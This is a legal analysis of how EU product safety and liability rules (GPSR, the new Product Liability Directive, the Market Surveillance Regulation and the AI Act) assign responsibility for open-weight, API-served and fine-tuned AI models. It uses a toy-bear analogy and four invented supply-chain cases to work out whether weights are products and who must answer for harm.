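# EU product safety and liability rules for distributed AI models: who is the responsible operator?

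## What do the rules require, and how do AI models reach their users?

European Union (EU) law on consumer products consists of two sets of rules. Product safety law lets public authorities keep dangerous products away from consumers. Product liability law lets people claim money from a business when a defective product has harmed them. Both assign duties by role in the supply chain, such as the manufacturer who makes a product, the importer who brings it into the EU, and the distributor who passes it on. Lawmakers developed these roles for physical goods such as toys and furniture. AI models now reach consumers along chains that can be just as long, but businesses in these chains often supply a file that anyone can copy and alter, or only access to a model running on a remote computer. It is therefore often unclear which business is responsible for the finished product, and whether any business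 in the chain is based in the EU.

### Safety law and liability law

If a talking plush bear from China has plastic eyes that come loose when a toddler chews them, safety law allows authorities to act before a child chokes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, gives this power to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products. If the bear is liable to endanger its users in foreseeable use, the authority requires the business concerned to fix the problem. If the business fails to do so, the authority ensures that the bear is withdrawn from shops, recalled from people's homes, or kept off the market. The dispute is between the state and the business, and parents may get a refund through a recall but not damages.

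Liability law applies after harm has occurred, in this case after a child has choked. The family can claim under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive (PLD). They have to prove that the bear was defective, that the child suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. They can claim even if no authority has examined the bear.

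When a court judges whether a product was defective under the PLD, it takes account of the safety rules for that product and of any recall. A manufacturer who reports an accident to the authorities, as safety law requires, does not admit liability by doing so.

### Four laws and their dates

The Market Surveillance Regulation has applied since 16 July 2021, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020* (2025). It gives authorities enforcement powers but does not define what makes a product safe. They can demand technical documents and, where they need it to judge compliance, access to embedded software. They can ask a business for details of its supply chain, inspect its premises unannounced, and buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. They can also order an online offer taken down if nothing else will remove a serious risk.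 Except in urgent cases, the business first gets at least ten working days to give its side. These rules apply to products covered by "harmonisation legislation", meaning EU laws that each set common requirements for one class of goods. In 2019 the regulation's annex listed seventy such laws, including those on toys, lifts and radio equipment.

Many of the products consumers buy fall outside the seventy laws. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), states in its preamble that legislators could not in practice adopt a law for every consumer product that exists or may one day exist. The GPSR fills the gap with a general duty on businesses in the supply chain to supply only safe products. It replaced a 2001 directive and has applied in the EU and Northern Ireland since 13 December 2024, according to the UK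 government's guidance *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety* (2025). Where a harmonisation law already covers some of a product's risks, the GPSR's safety requirement applies only to the others.

Under the GPSR, a product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with its use, at a level consistent with strong protection of health, including mental health. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of a design that causes depression, anxiety or poor sleep, a risk especially relevant to companion apps. The guidelines are not binding; only the regulation and the Court of Justice's rulings are. The safety assessment must also cover any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" of the product. Before the first sale,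 the manufacturer must analyse the risks and write technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. The GPSR gives authorities most of the powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation to enforce these duties.

The PLD replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly includes software as a product. It now covers products placed on the market (first supplied in the EU in the course of business) or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to apply only to products from before that date. Read literally, neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May 2026.

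A second complication is that the PLD is a directive, which each member state has to write into national law, whereas the GPSR and the Market Surveillance Regulation bind businesses directly. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and not every state is ready. In Austria, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the consultation on a draft product liability act ended on 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a national law exists, an injured person there cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Januschewsky, a communications professional in Austria who is about to let outsiders test a first app, argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for one-person and small firms that build software. This is one practitioner's view, but it is understandable, because the PLD covers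 anybody who offers a plugin or an app commercially, whatever the size of the business or the level of risk.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only one of the four laws written for AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned uses, such as harmful manipulation, through high-risk uses with heavy duties, to systems with few duties or none. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act also covers importers and distributors. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own systems.

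The AI Act takes effect in stages, and some of its dates changed in 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product or serves as its safety component, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. The Act's heaviest duties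 for AI inside consumer goods are therefore still about twenty months away.

### The roles, with an imported toy as the example

The GPSR and the Market Surveillance Regulation define the roles in nearly the same words. The bear can pass through all of them.

| Role | Definition in short | In the bear's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark | The Chinese toy company whose name is on the label, even if another factory does the sewing |
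| Authorised representative | A person in the EU with the manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks | An agency in Lisbon that answers letters from the authorities |
| Importer | A person established in the EU who places a product from outside it on the EU market | A wholesaler in Rotterdam who buys the bears in China and sells them on |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the chain who makes the product available | A toy shop in Lyon |
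| Fulfilment service provider | A business that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for goods it does not own; postal and parcel carriers do not count | A warehouse in Poland that stores the bears and sends them to buyers |
| Provider of an online marketplace | An intermediary whose site or app lets consumers conclude contracts with traders | The website on which the Chinese company lists the bear |

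The first five are "economic operators". Running a marketplace does not by itself make a business an economic operator, but marketplaces have duties of their own. The "responsible person" is a role that one of the economic operators in the EU must take on, so that the authorities have someone to contact for documents and corrective action.

A business's role depends on what it does with a particular product. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a company resells some goods as it bought them and sells others under its own brand. It is a distributor of the first and a manufacturer of the second, even though it may have made neither. The shop in Lyon would become the bear's manufacturer if it sewed its own label on. Someone who altered the bear in a way that might affect its safety and then sold it would also become its manufacturer, because such a change is legally a "substantial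 modification".

The bear in the example needs an operator in the EU under Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation because toys have their own harmonisation law. Bookcases have no such law, so the same requirement comes from the GPSR. Which regulation applies mostly affects the paperwork for the bear's maker, but for software it can determine which duties apply at all.

The PLD uses the same terms but defines some of them differently. Its definition of manufacturer includes a person who develops a product for their own use. Its economic operators also include the makers of components and the providers of "related services", which are digital services without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. Its definition of importer omits the words "established within the Union", which appear in the two safety regulations.

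### Why someone inside the Union has to answer

When a bear was imported through Rotterdam, the authorities had a business in the EU they could pursue. Online, a seller in Shenzhen can post the bear straight to a buyer in Ghent, and a Belgian authority has little power over a company with no office or agent in the Union. The preambles of both safety regulations give direct online selling as the reason for requiring an operator in the EU. The Market Surveillance Regulation also added fulfilment service providers to the list of operators so that authorities could act against them, because warehouses like the Polish one did much of an importer's work without always fitting the legal definition of an importer.

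The Commission originally proposed the requirement for nearly all goods covered by harmonisation legislation. Parliament and the Council limited it to products under eighteen laws, and it has applied to those products since July 2021. The GPSR then extended it to consumer products not covered by harmonisation legislation.

Compliance has so far been poor where it matters most, in online sales from outside the EU. According to the Commission's report on Article 4, authorities from eleven member states examined 215 such offers in the second half of 2023. They asked who the operator in the Union was and got a name in 43% of cases. When they wrote to those named, only 34% of the requests led to a confirmation, so 31 of the 215 offers, or 14%, complied. Ordinary checks, which also cover other sales channels, found far fewer problems, with no operator indicated in 7% of cases and false details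 in another 5%. Half of the authorities that answered a survey had seen no change in overall compliance since the rule began. These are early figures, from before the GPSR applied, and they concern physical goods, which customs officials can inspect at the border, unlike downloads.

### How a model travels

Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as large files. The developer can keep these files on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them, which makes the model "open-weight".

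A developer who publishes a model usually uploads its files to a hosting hub such as Hugging Face, with a licence and a page that describes the model. Anyone who accepts the licence can download a copy. The copy then runs without the developer's involvement, on a rented server or, if the model is small enough, on a laptop. The developer cannot switch it off, and uploading an improved version to the hub does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

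People also change the models they download. Fine-tuning means further training on new data, which can give a model a specialism or a personality, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It takes far less computing power than the original training, and the result is often a small add-on file that works only with the original weights. People also compress models through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. Many people upload their variants to the hub under their own names, and others build on those in turn. Most variants of a popular model therefore come from people the original developer has never met.

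In the other route, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. A customer's software sends text to those servers through an API, a connection between programs, and receives the model's answer. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. Large cloud companies add another layer by offering catalogues from which a business can rent many developers' models, both closed and open-weight, under one contract. A reseller may buy access from the developer or through such a catalogue, add standing instructions and a user interface, and sell the result under its own brand. The consumer sees only the resulting app or website and may be unable to tell which model it uses.

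One product can combine several of these routes. A homework app might rely on a reseller that rents from a cloud catalogue. The catalogue, in turn, might run a compressed version of someone else's fine-tune of an open-weight model from another continent.

Such chains include some well-known US companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb has used Qwen, from Alibaba, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has used Kimi, from Moonshot AI. These two examples, both from US companies, do not measure market share, but they show that a well-known brand can use a model from a developer in another jurisdiction.

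### Four cases

Four invented cases cover the main routes to users. They differ in who holds the weights, who has changed them, whose name the consumer sees, and whether anybody pays.

In the download scenario, a developer in China posts a model's weights, free of charge, on a US company's hub. A firm in the EU downloads them and builds a consumer chatbot on the unmodified weights. The developer earns nothing from the download and has no dealings with the firm beyond the licence.

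In the fine-tuning case, a Dutch firm trains the same weights further so that the model behaves as a friend or partner who remembers the user and keeps up a relationship over months. The firm sells the result as a companion app. The model's weights and purpose now both differ from those of the version the Chinese developer published.

In the resale case, a German firm sells a US developer's model under its own brand. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the firm accesses it through an API. The firm never has a copy of the weights and cannot inspect or alter them. Customers see the German firm's name, but the developer can replace the underlying model at any time.

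In the volunteer case, a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model and posts the variant on a hub, where anyone can download it for free. No company is involved, and the hobbyist earns no revenue. The hobbyist does not know who downloads the files, and some downloaders may be businesses.

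## Is an AI model a product, and which EU law governs its safety?

The supply-chain roles exist only in relation to products. If a weights file is not a product, the Chinese developer in the download case has no duties under the GPSR and owes nobody compensation under the PLD, even if running the file causes harm. Each law has its own definition of a product, and neither definition mentions AI models.

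### The GPSR definition

Article 3(1) of the GPSR defines a product as "any item" supplied or made available, whether for payment or free, "including in the context of providing a service". The item must be intended for consumers, or consumers must be likely to use it under reasonably foreseeable conditions even if it was not intended for them.

The definition does not contain the word "software", but in its 2025 guidelines the European Commission interprets "any item" as covering tangible, intangible and mixed items, and gives apps, software and chatbots as examples. The Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions* also says the definition covers standalone software, but adds that the GPSR regulates only the safety aspects of software. Neither document binds a court.

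The Commission's reading is the more convincing one, at least for finished software, because parts of the GPSR make little sense if every item has to be physical. A safety assessment must consider "non-embedded items" that determine, change or complete the way another product works, as well as learning functions and cybersecurity. A company could still contest this reading on two grounds. First, the GPSR requires manufacturers to put a batch or serial number and a postal address on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document, which doesn't suit downloads well. Second, when the same legislators wanted the PLD to cover software seventeen months later, they explicitly included software in the definition.

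Free supply is no obstacle, since the definition expressly includes it. (The GPSR's duties also require a commercial activity, which is a separate condition and a difficult one for free releases.)

Services are harder to classify. Under recital 17 of the GPSR, services fall outside the regulation, but products that consumers receive or are directly exposed to during a service fall within it. The Commission's examples of such products are a rented bike, a fitness machine that the customer operates, and the ink in a tattoo studio. The GPSR excludes vehicles, such as buses, that a transport company itself operates for its passengers.

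A chatbot on a remote server seems closer to the fitness machine than to the bus. The consumer decides what to type and uses the software directly, as with the machine, although the provider runs the hardware and the consumer never receives a copy of anything, as on a bus. The exclusion for vehicles is also limited to transport, and many of the chatbots the Commission had in mind must run remotely. However, no article of the GPSR deals with cloud software, so a court would have to decide by analogy.

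The different forms of a model differ most in whether they meet the requirement of likely consumer use. A finished chatbot for the public easily meets it. API access sold only to businesses probably does not, because products for exclusively professional use stay outside the GPSR unless consumers are reasonably likely to use them. For weights, the answer depends on the model and could differ between two models from the same developer. The GPSR covers professional products that have "migrated to the consumer market", such as renovation products sold in do-it-yourself shops. A compressed model that runs on a laptop has arguably migrated in the same way, but a model that needs a rack of servers has not.

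| Element of the definition | Weights file | API access | Finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any item" | Probably, if intangible items count; the Commission names software, not weights | Doubtful, since the buyer gets access and no copy | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Supplied for payment or free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the context of a service | Not needed for a download | Needed, because the model stays on the server | Needed if the chatbot runs remotely |
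| Likely use by consumers | Likely for small models, unlikely for very large ones | Unlikely if only businesses can buy it | Yes |

In the resale case, the German firm's branded chatbot is the consumer product, and the API access behind it probably is not one. In the download case, the EU firm's chatbot is a product whether or not a court would also treat the Chinese developer's file as one.

### The PLD definition

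Article 4(1) of the PLD covers all "movables", a legal term for things other than land and buildings, and expressly includes software. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied as software-as-a-service. The German firm's customers are therefore using a product for the purposes of liability law, even though they never download anything. Under the GPSR, that conclusion rests on analogy.

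The PLD also excludes services as such, but a related service counts as a component of a product if the product's manufacturer controls its integration. The examples in recital 17 include live traffic data in a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other devices.

Recital 13 also excludes information from the definition of a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". This exclusion appears only in the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot override an article. The directive defines neither "software" nor "information", which makes weights hard to classify because they have features of both.

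Technical usage offers a court only limited help. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Many of the model definitions merely described a model as part of a system. The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses those parameters. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a weights file with its architecture is a model, and a chatbot is a system.

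### Are weights software, a component or information?

The argument that weights are software runs as follows.

1. The PLD covers software, however someone supplies it.
2. Software is whatever determines what a computer does when it runs.
3. A model's weights largely determine its answers. The program that runs them is generic, and the same program can run thousands of different models.
4. Weights are therefore software.

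The second premise is weak because people usually think of software as a set of instructions, and weights are numbers that do nothing until another program loads them. Needing another program should not by itself disqualify them, since a Python script also does nothing until another program runs it. Recital 32 gives the argument some support by referring to the public's legitimate expectation that a product's "software and underlying algorithms" prevent hazardous behaviour. A language model's developer can meet that expectation partly through filters, but mostly through training, and the results of training are in the weights.

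The opposing argument, that weights are information, starts from different recitals.

1. Digital files as such are not products (recital 16), and neither is their content (recital 13).
2. A weights file is a digital file whose content is a long list of numbers.
3. The legislators made an express exception for digital manufacturing files, such as the design that a 3D printer follows. They made none for weights.
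4. Weights are therefore outside the directive.

The third premise is the strong one, because a 3D-printing file also controls a machine and the legislators evidently thought that it needed its own mention. The second premise, however, would apply equally to any program, since every program is a long list of numbers in a file. People watch or read media files and e-books, which do harm, if at all, through what the audience then does, but nobody reads weights in this way. The source code exclusion fits this distinction if "mere" source code means code as text to study, as opposed to code that somebody runs. Besides the weights, a typical upload to a model hub contains configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model.

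A third argument avoids the dispute over what software is.

1. A finished chatbot is software, and so it is a product.
2. A component is any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or inter-connected with it.
3. The weights are an intangible item inside the chatbot.
4. Weights in a finished chatbot are therefore a component.

This argument might succeed even if weights were only information, because live traffic data can count as part of a navigation system. It also agrees with recital 97 of the AI Act, which describes models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. It is the safest of the three arguments, but it works only once somebody has built the weights into a product. The hobbyist's file in the volunteer case is not a component of anything while it sits on the hub, and a consumer who downloads and runs it at home would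 have to rely on the argument that weights are software. Whether the component's maker then has to pay depends on further conditions, including who controlled its integration.

Another phrase in recital 13 favours the model developer. The recital treats a developer or producer of software as a manufacturer, "including AI system providers" as the AI Act defines them. It does not mention providers of general-purpose models, although the AI Act, adopted four months earlier, gives them separate duties. A developer's lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate. But the word "including" suggests that AI system providers are only an example, and a model developer is a "developer or producer of software" if weights are software. The omission therefore weakens the first argument somewhat but does not affect the component argument.

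Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them, not with the developer of the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had elicited the content. The case carries no authority in the EU, but a companion app's own prompts and settings raise the same question of fact, and a European court would need evidence of what the model does without them.

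### Harmful answers and the Krone judgment

Even if a chatbot is a product, a dangerous answer does not necessarily make it defective. The nearest precedent concerns a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, lost twice, and appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court. That court asked the Court of Justice whether an inaccurate health tip could make a physical copy of a newspaper a defective product, according to *VI v KRONE* (2021) by the barristers' chambers 2TG.

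The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that inaccurate advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the 1985 liability directive, courts judged defectiveness by a product's inherent characteristics, including its presentation and use. The advice, which was about horseradish, was a service and not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics, because the newspaper was merely its medium. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not liable without fault, although the reader could still try other grounds, such as negligence. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, calls the outcome correct but does not accept all of the Court's arguments.

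A companion app that gives a user the same horseradish advice is more than a medium for it, because a chatbot composes its answer from its weights and instructions. If it tends to give dangerous answers, that tendency is a characteristic of the software, much as a wrong reading comes from a badly calibrated thermometer. In *Krone*, by contrast, the ink and paper had no part in the columnist's error. The firm that sells the app would argue that recital 13 of the new directive excludes information just as *Krone* did, but that argument depends on treating the app as only a medium.

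Some wording in the new directive supports the injured user. Recital 13 refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. These passages make it hard to apply *Krone* unchanged to generated text. *Krone* would fit better where a chatbot finds a newspaper column and reproduces it accurately, because the error then comes from the columnist. It has little bearing on an app that deepens a user's isolation over months of conversation, perhaps without a single inaccurate sentence.

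No court can have ruled on this point under the new directive yet, because the directive does not cover any product already on the market. *Krone* also concerned only compensation, so it gives a market surveillance authority no reason to ignore a chatbot's dangerous answers when assessing the chatbot under the GPSR.

### Which harms count?

The GPSR measures a risk to health or safety by the probability and severity of harm. Its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and mentions the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for children. The Commission's guidelines also count damage to consumers' cognitive abilities. Environmental harm counts only if it affects people's health.

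Cybersecurity matters where an attack could make the product unsafe, for example if an outsider could change the instructions of a child's chatbot. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, treats safety-related cyber risks and the loss of a device's connection as part of product safety. The paper concludes that a provider of AI agents must assess such risks under both general product law and the Cyber Resilience Act.

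Mental harm must be more serious to qualify for compensation than to justify action by an authority. The PLD covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its preamble describes damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the victim's general state of health and that could require therapy. An authority could therefore act against a companion app that keeps many teenagers awake, even though most of them would have no claim for damages.

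The PLD is the broader law for other harms. It covers the loss or corruption of private data, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work. If an AI agent wipes a family's photos, the family may claim the cost of restoring them, although nobody's health was at risk. If the family can restore them from a free backup, there may be no material loss to compensate.

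| Harm from an AI product | Safety risk under the GPSR? | Damage under the PLD? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns after following a chatbot's advice | Yes | Yes, if the answer makes the chatbot defective |
| Depression | Yes | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Poor sleep | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Only as part of a medically recognised condition |
| Deleted private photos | Not without a danger to health or safety | Yes |
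| Savings lost on a bad investment tip | No | No |
| Leaked private conversations | Not by itself | No |
| Discrimination or a damaged reputation | Not by itself | No |

The exclusions under the PLD come largely from its preamble, which lists pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still give the victim a claim. The GPSR has no comparable list, so the answers in its column are based on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) similarly exclude reputational harm, purely financial loss and mere inconvenience from what counts as endangering health or safety under the AI Act. But their example of mental harm is psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary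 tasks, which is more severe than the examples for the GPSR.

### Does the AI Act displace the GPSR?

The GPSR applies to a product only where other safety laws leave gaps. A chatbot with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Device Regulation. According to *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient support chatbots, whether a chatbot qualifies depends on the intended use that the manufacturer declares and regulators assess. The Dutch firm's companion app could therefore become a medical device if the firm advertised it as a treatment for depression.

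Product law also provides one of the ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk under the AI Act. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws that the Act lists, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance may be a safety component, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating is not. The Commission expects many consumer AI systems to fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

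An ordinary chatbot or companion app will usually not be high-risk under the AI Act, but its provider must still design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty causes a large problem under Article 2(1) of the GPSR.

Under Article 2(1) of the GPSR, the general duty to supply only safe products does not apply to risks covered by harmonisation legislation. But if that legislation imposes "specific requirements" on a product, none of the operators' duties in Chapter III, Section 1 apply to it. These include the manufacturer's risk analysis and technical documentation, and the rule that a product needs a responsible person in the EU. On a literal reading, one duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI would remove all of them.

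The literal reading has good support in the text. Recital 156 of the AI Act describes the Act as "Union harmonisation legislation". Article 74 applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems and provides that the Regulation's references to products include every AI system within the Act's scope. The disclosure duty is a specific requirement in the ordinary sense of the words. It does not have to concern safety, because the block exclusion refers to "specific requirements", whereas the sentence just before it refers to "specific safety requirements".

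The other reading relies on the legislators' stated intent. In Recital 166 of the AI Act, they wrote that AI systems that are not high-risk should nevertheless be safe, and that the GPSR "would apply as a safety net". Article 2(9) leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unaffected. The Commission's GPSR guidelines likewise assign the safety risks of low-risk AI products to the GPSR. On this view, a disclosure duty is not the kind of requirement that should displace safety rules. The Commission describes the aim of the transparency duties as preventing manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, not injury or illness.

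Research on chatbots gives this second reading practical support. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act's transparency rules do little against a chatbot that worsens a person's mental state over weeks or years, because the harm can occur even when the user knows that the chatbot is a machine. Krook adds that labels may even increase trust. In one case Krook cites, a chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself. Its developer had built it on GPT-J, an open-source model. If disclosure does not reduce this risk, it is strange for a disclosure duty to displace the rules that require a manufacturer to analyse the risk.

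Recital 156 also states that most AI systems are not subject to specific requirements under the Act, so it supports both readings less than it first appears to. A spam filter therefore keeps all its GPSR duties on either reading, while a chatbot belongs to the minority with a transparency duty. Model weights on their own differ again, because Article 74 extends the word "product" to AI systems and does not mention models. Even if a consumer-ready weights file is a product under the GPSR, the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models are a weaker basis for the exclusion.

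### Would another law supply a responsible person?

On the literal reading, authorities could still act against a dangerous chatbot. Recital 156 confirms that they may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk. But there might be no business in the EU for them to direct those measures at, unless another law required one.

The Market Surveillance Regulation has such a rule in Article 4, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) explain in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems* that the regulation applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule. But Article 4 covers only products under the laws listed in its fifth paragraph, and the AI Act is not among them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), amended the AI Act and the regulations on aviation safety and machinery, but not this list. A chatbot inside the talking bear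 therefore has a responsible person because the bear is a toy, but the same chatbot offered as a website does not.

The AI Act separately requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, but only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. This requirement does not cover a low-risk chatbot as such.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, offers a partial answer. It sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. For risks the Act does not cover, its Article 11 applies Chapter III, Section 1 of the GPSR, including the responsible person requirement, as long as no other harmonisation law imposes specific safety requirements on the product. Without Article 11, the Act would displace the GPSR's operator duties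 for nearly every app, because it is itself harmonisation legislation with specific requirements. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI is hardly a safety requirement, so from December 2027 a downloadable companion app should need a responsible person even on the literal reading.

Article 11 may not reach a chatbot that consumers use solely through a browser, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers remote data processing only where it supports a product. The article also supports the literal reading, since it shows that the legislators used an operative provision when they wanted to restore the GPSR's operator duties, whereas the AI Act has only a recital about a safety net. But that difference may be an oversight. The problem was hard to overlook in the Cyber Resilience Act, which imposes requirements on almost all connected products, and easier to miss in the AI Act, which imposes few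 or no requirements on most AI systems.

On balance, the safety-net reading is better, because under the literal reading a label would leave a companion app with fewer safety duties than a bookcase. But an authority that fined a company for having no responsible person would have to defend the safety-net reading against the wording of Article 2(1), and only the Court of Justice could settle the question. The Dutch and German firms in the four cases are established in the EU, so authorities can reach them on either reading. The uncertainty matters most when a company outside the EU sells a browser-based chatbot directly to European consumers.

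## When is a model placed on the EU market, and does free release escape the rules?

Even if a weights file is a product, its developer has duties only once the file is on the EU market. Under the EU's GPSR, "making available on the market" means supplying a product in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. The wholesaler in Rotterdam places the bear on the market by selling it to the shop in Lyon, and the shop then makes it available by selling it to parents. The PLD and the AI Act define both terms in nearly the same words.

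A developer who gives a model away can argue that the supply did not take place on the EU market or was not commercial.

### Is the offer aimed at people in the EU?

Under Article 4 of the GPSR, a product offered for sale online counts as made available if the offer is targeted at consumers in the Union. That is the case if the business "directs, by any means, its activities" to at least one member state. The European Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case analysis and list the relevant factors:

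- the areas to which the seller can dispatch the product
- the languages of the offer or the ordering process
- the means of payment
- the use of a member state's currency, or of a domain name registered there

The Market Surveillance Regulation has a parallel rule for "end users", which include businesses. Its preamble adds that a website does not target a country merely because people there can open it.

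Most of these factors help little in deciding whether a free worldwide download targets EU consumers. The file can reach every member state, as can any file on the internet, and there is no payment or currency to consider. A page in English suits Irish readers, but English is also the usual language of model hubs everywhere. A page advertising the model's ability in Polish and Greek would be better evidence, as would a document the developer published to comply with EU law. Without such evidence, an upload probably does not target EU consumers.

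It is doubtful whether Article 4 applies to free downloads, because it covers products "offered for sale". If it does not, the general definition applies, and a download by someone in Spain might count as a supply on the Union market even if the developer never targeted Spain. On this reading, a developer who did not target the EU would fall outside the GPSR if they charged five euros for the file, but not if they gave it away. Applying the targeting test to free offers as well makes more sense, but the text does not require it.

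An API is easier to assess, because a developer that accepts EU billing addresses, charges in euros and adds local VAT is directing its activities to the EU. But Article 4 concerns consumers, so an API open only to registered businesses does not meet the test. If anyone with a payment card can open an account, the offer reaches consumers, but it is still unclear whether access to a model without a copy of it is a product under the GPSR.

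### The Commission's examples for general-purpose models

The PLD and the AI Act contain no targeting test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market under the AI Act, including the first upload to a public hub for direct download on the Union market, the first offer through an API or a cloud service, and the first copy installed on a customer's own servers. A developer also places its model on the market by building it into a web chatbot or a mobile app. Even internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union.

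On this approach, uploading a model for worldwide download or opening an API to EU accounts places the model on the EU market that day, regardless of language or currency.

The guidelines also cover developers who never deal with anyone in the EU. Suppose a US developer supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Italy. The model then counts as placed on the EU market together with the app, and the US developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The firm in Singapore then becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

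This lets developers avoid the AI Act, but not necessarily the PLD. The guidelines state that they do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". A developer whose licence forbids use in the EU could argue in court that it supplied nothing to the Union market. The argument would be much weaker if the developer left the download open to EU addresses and knew that people there were using it.

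### A copy, a version or a model?

The date on which a product was placed on the market determines which law applies to it and when certain duties end. Under the European Commission's GPSR guidelines, placing on the market must be judged "at the level of every specific unit", so each unit counts as a separate product. This works well for goods such as teddy bears. If a company sells the same bear for twenty years and a new law takes effect during that time, the bears already sold stay under the old law, while every later bear has to comply with the new one.

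A software developer uploads a file once, and the hub sends an identical copy to everyone who requests it, so there is no production run. If each download is a unit, the model is placed on the market thousands of times a day, and the developer's duty to keep technical documentation for ten years restarts each time. The idea of a unit fits a remote chatbot even less well, since its users receive no copy. Its operator may run a hundred copies of the same weights and start more when demand rises, and it would be absurd to treat each of these as a newly marketed product.

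DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that product law concepts fit software poorly, and that placing software on the market requires a transfer of usage rights as well as a download. This requirement would change little for open-weight models, because the licence grants those rights to everyone who accepts it.

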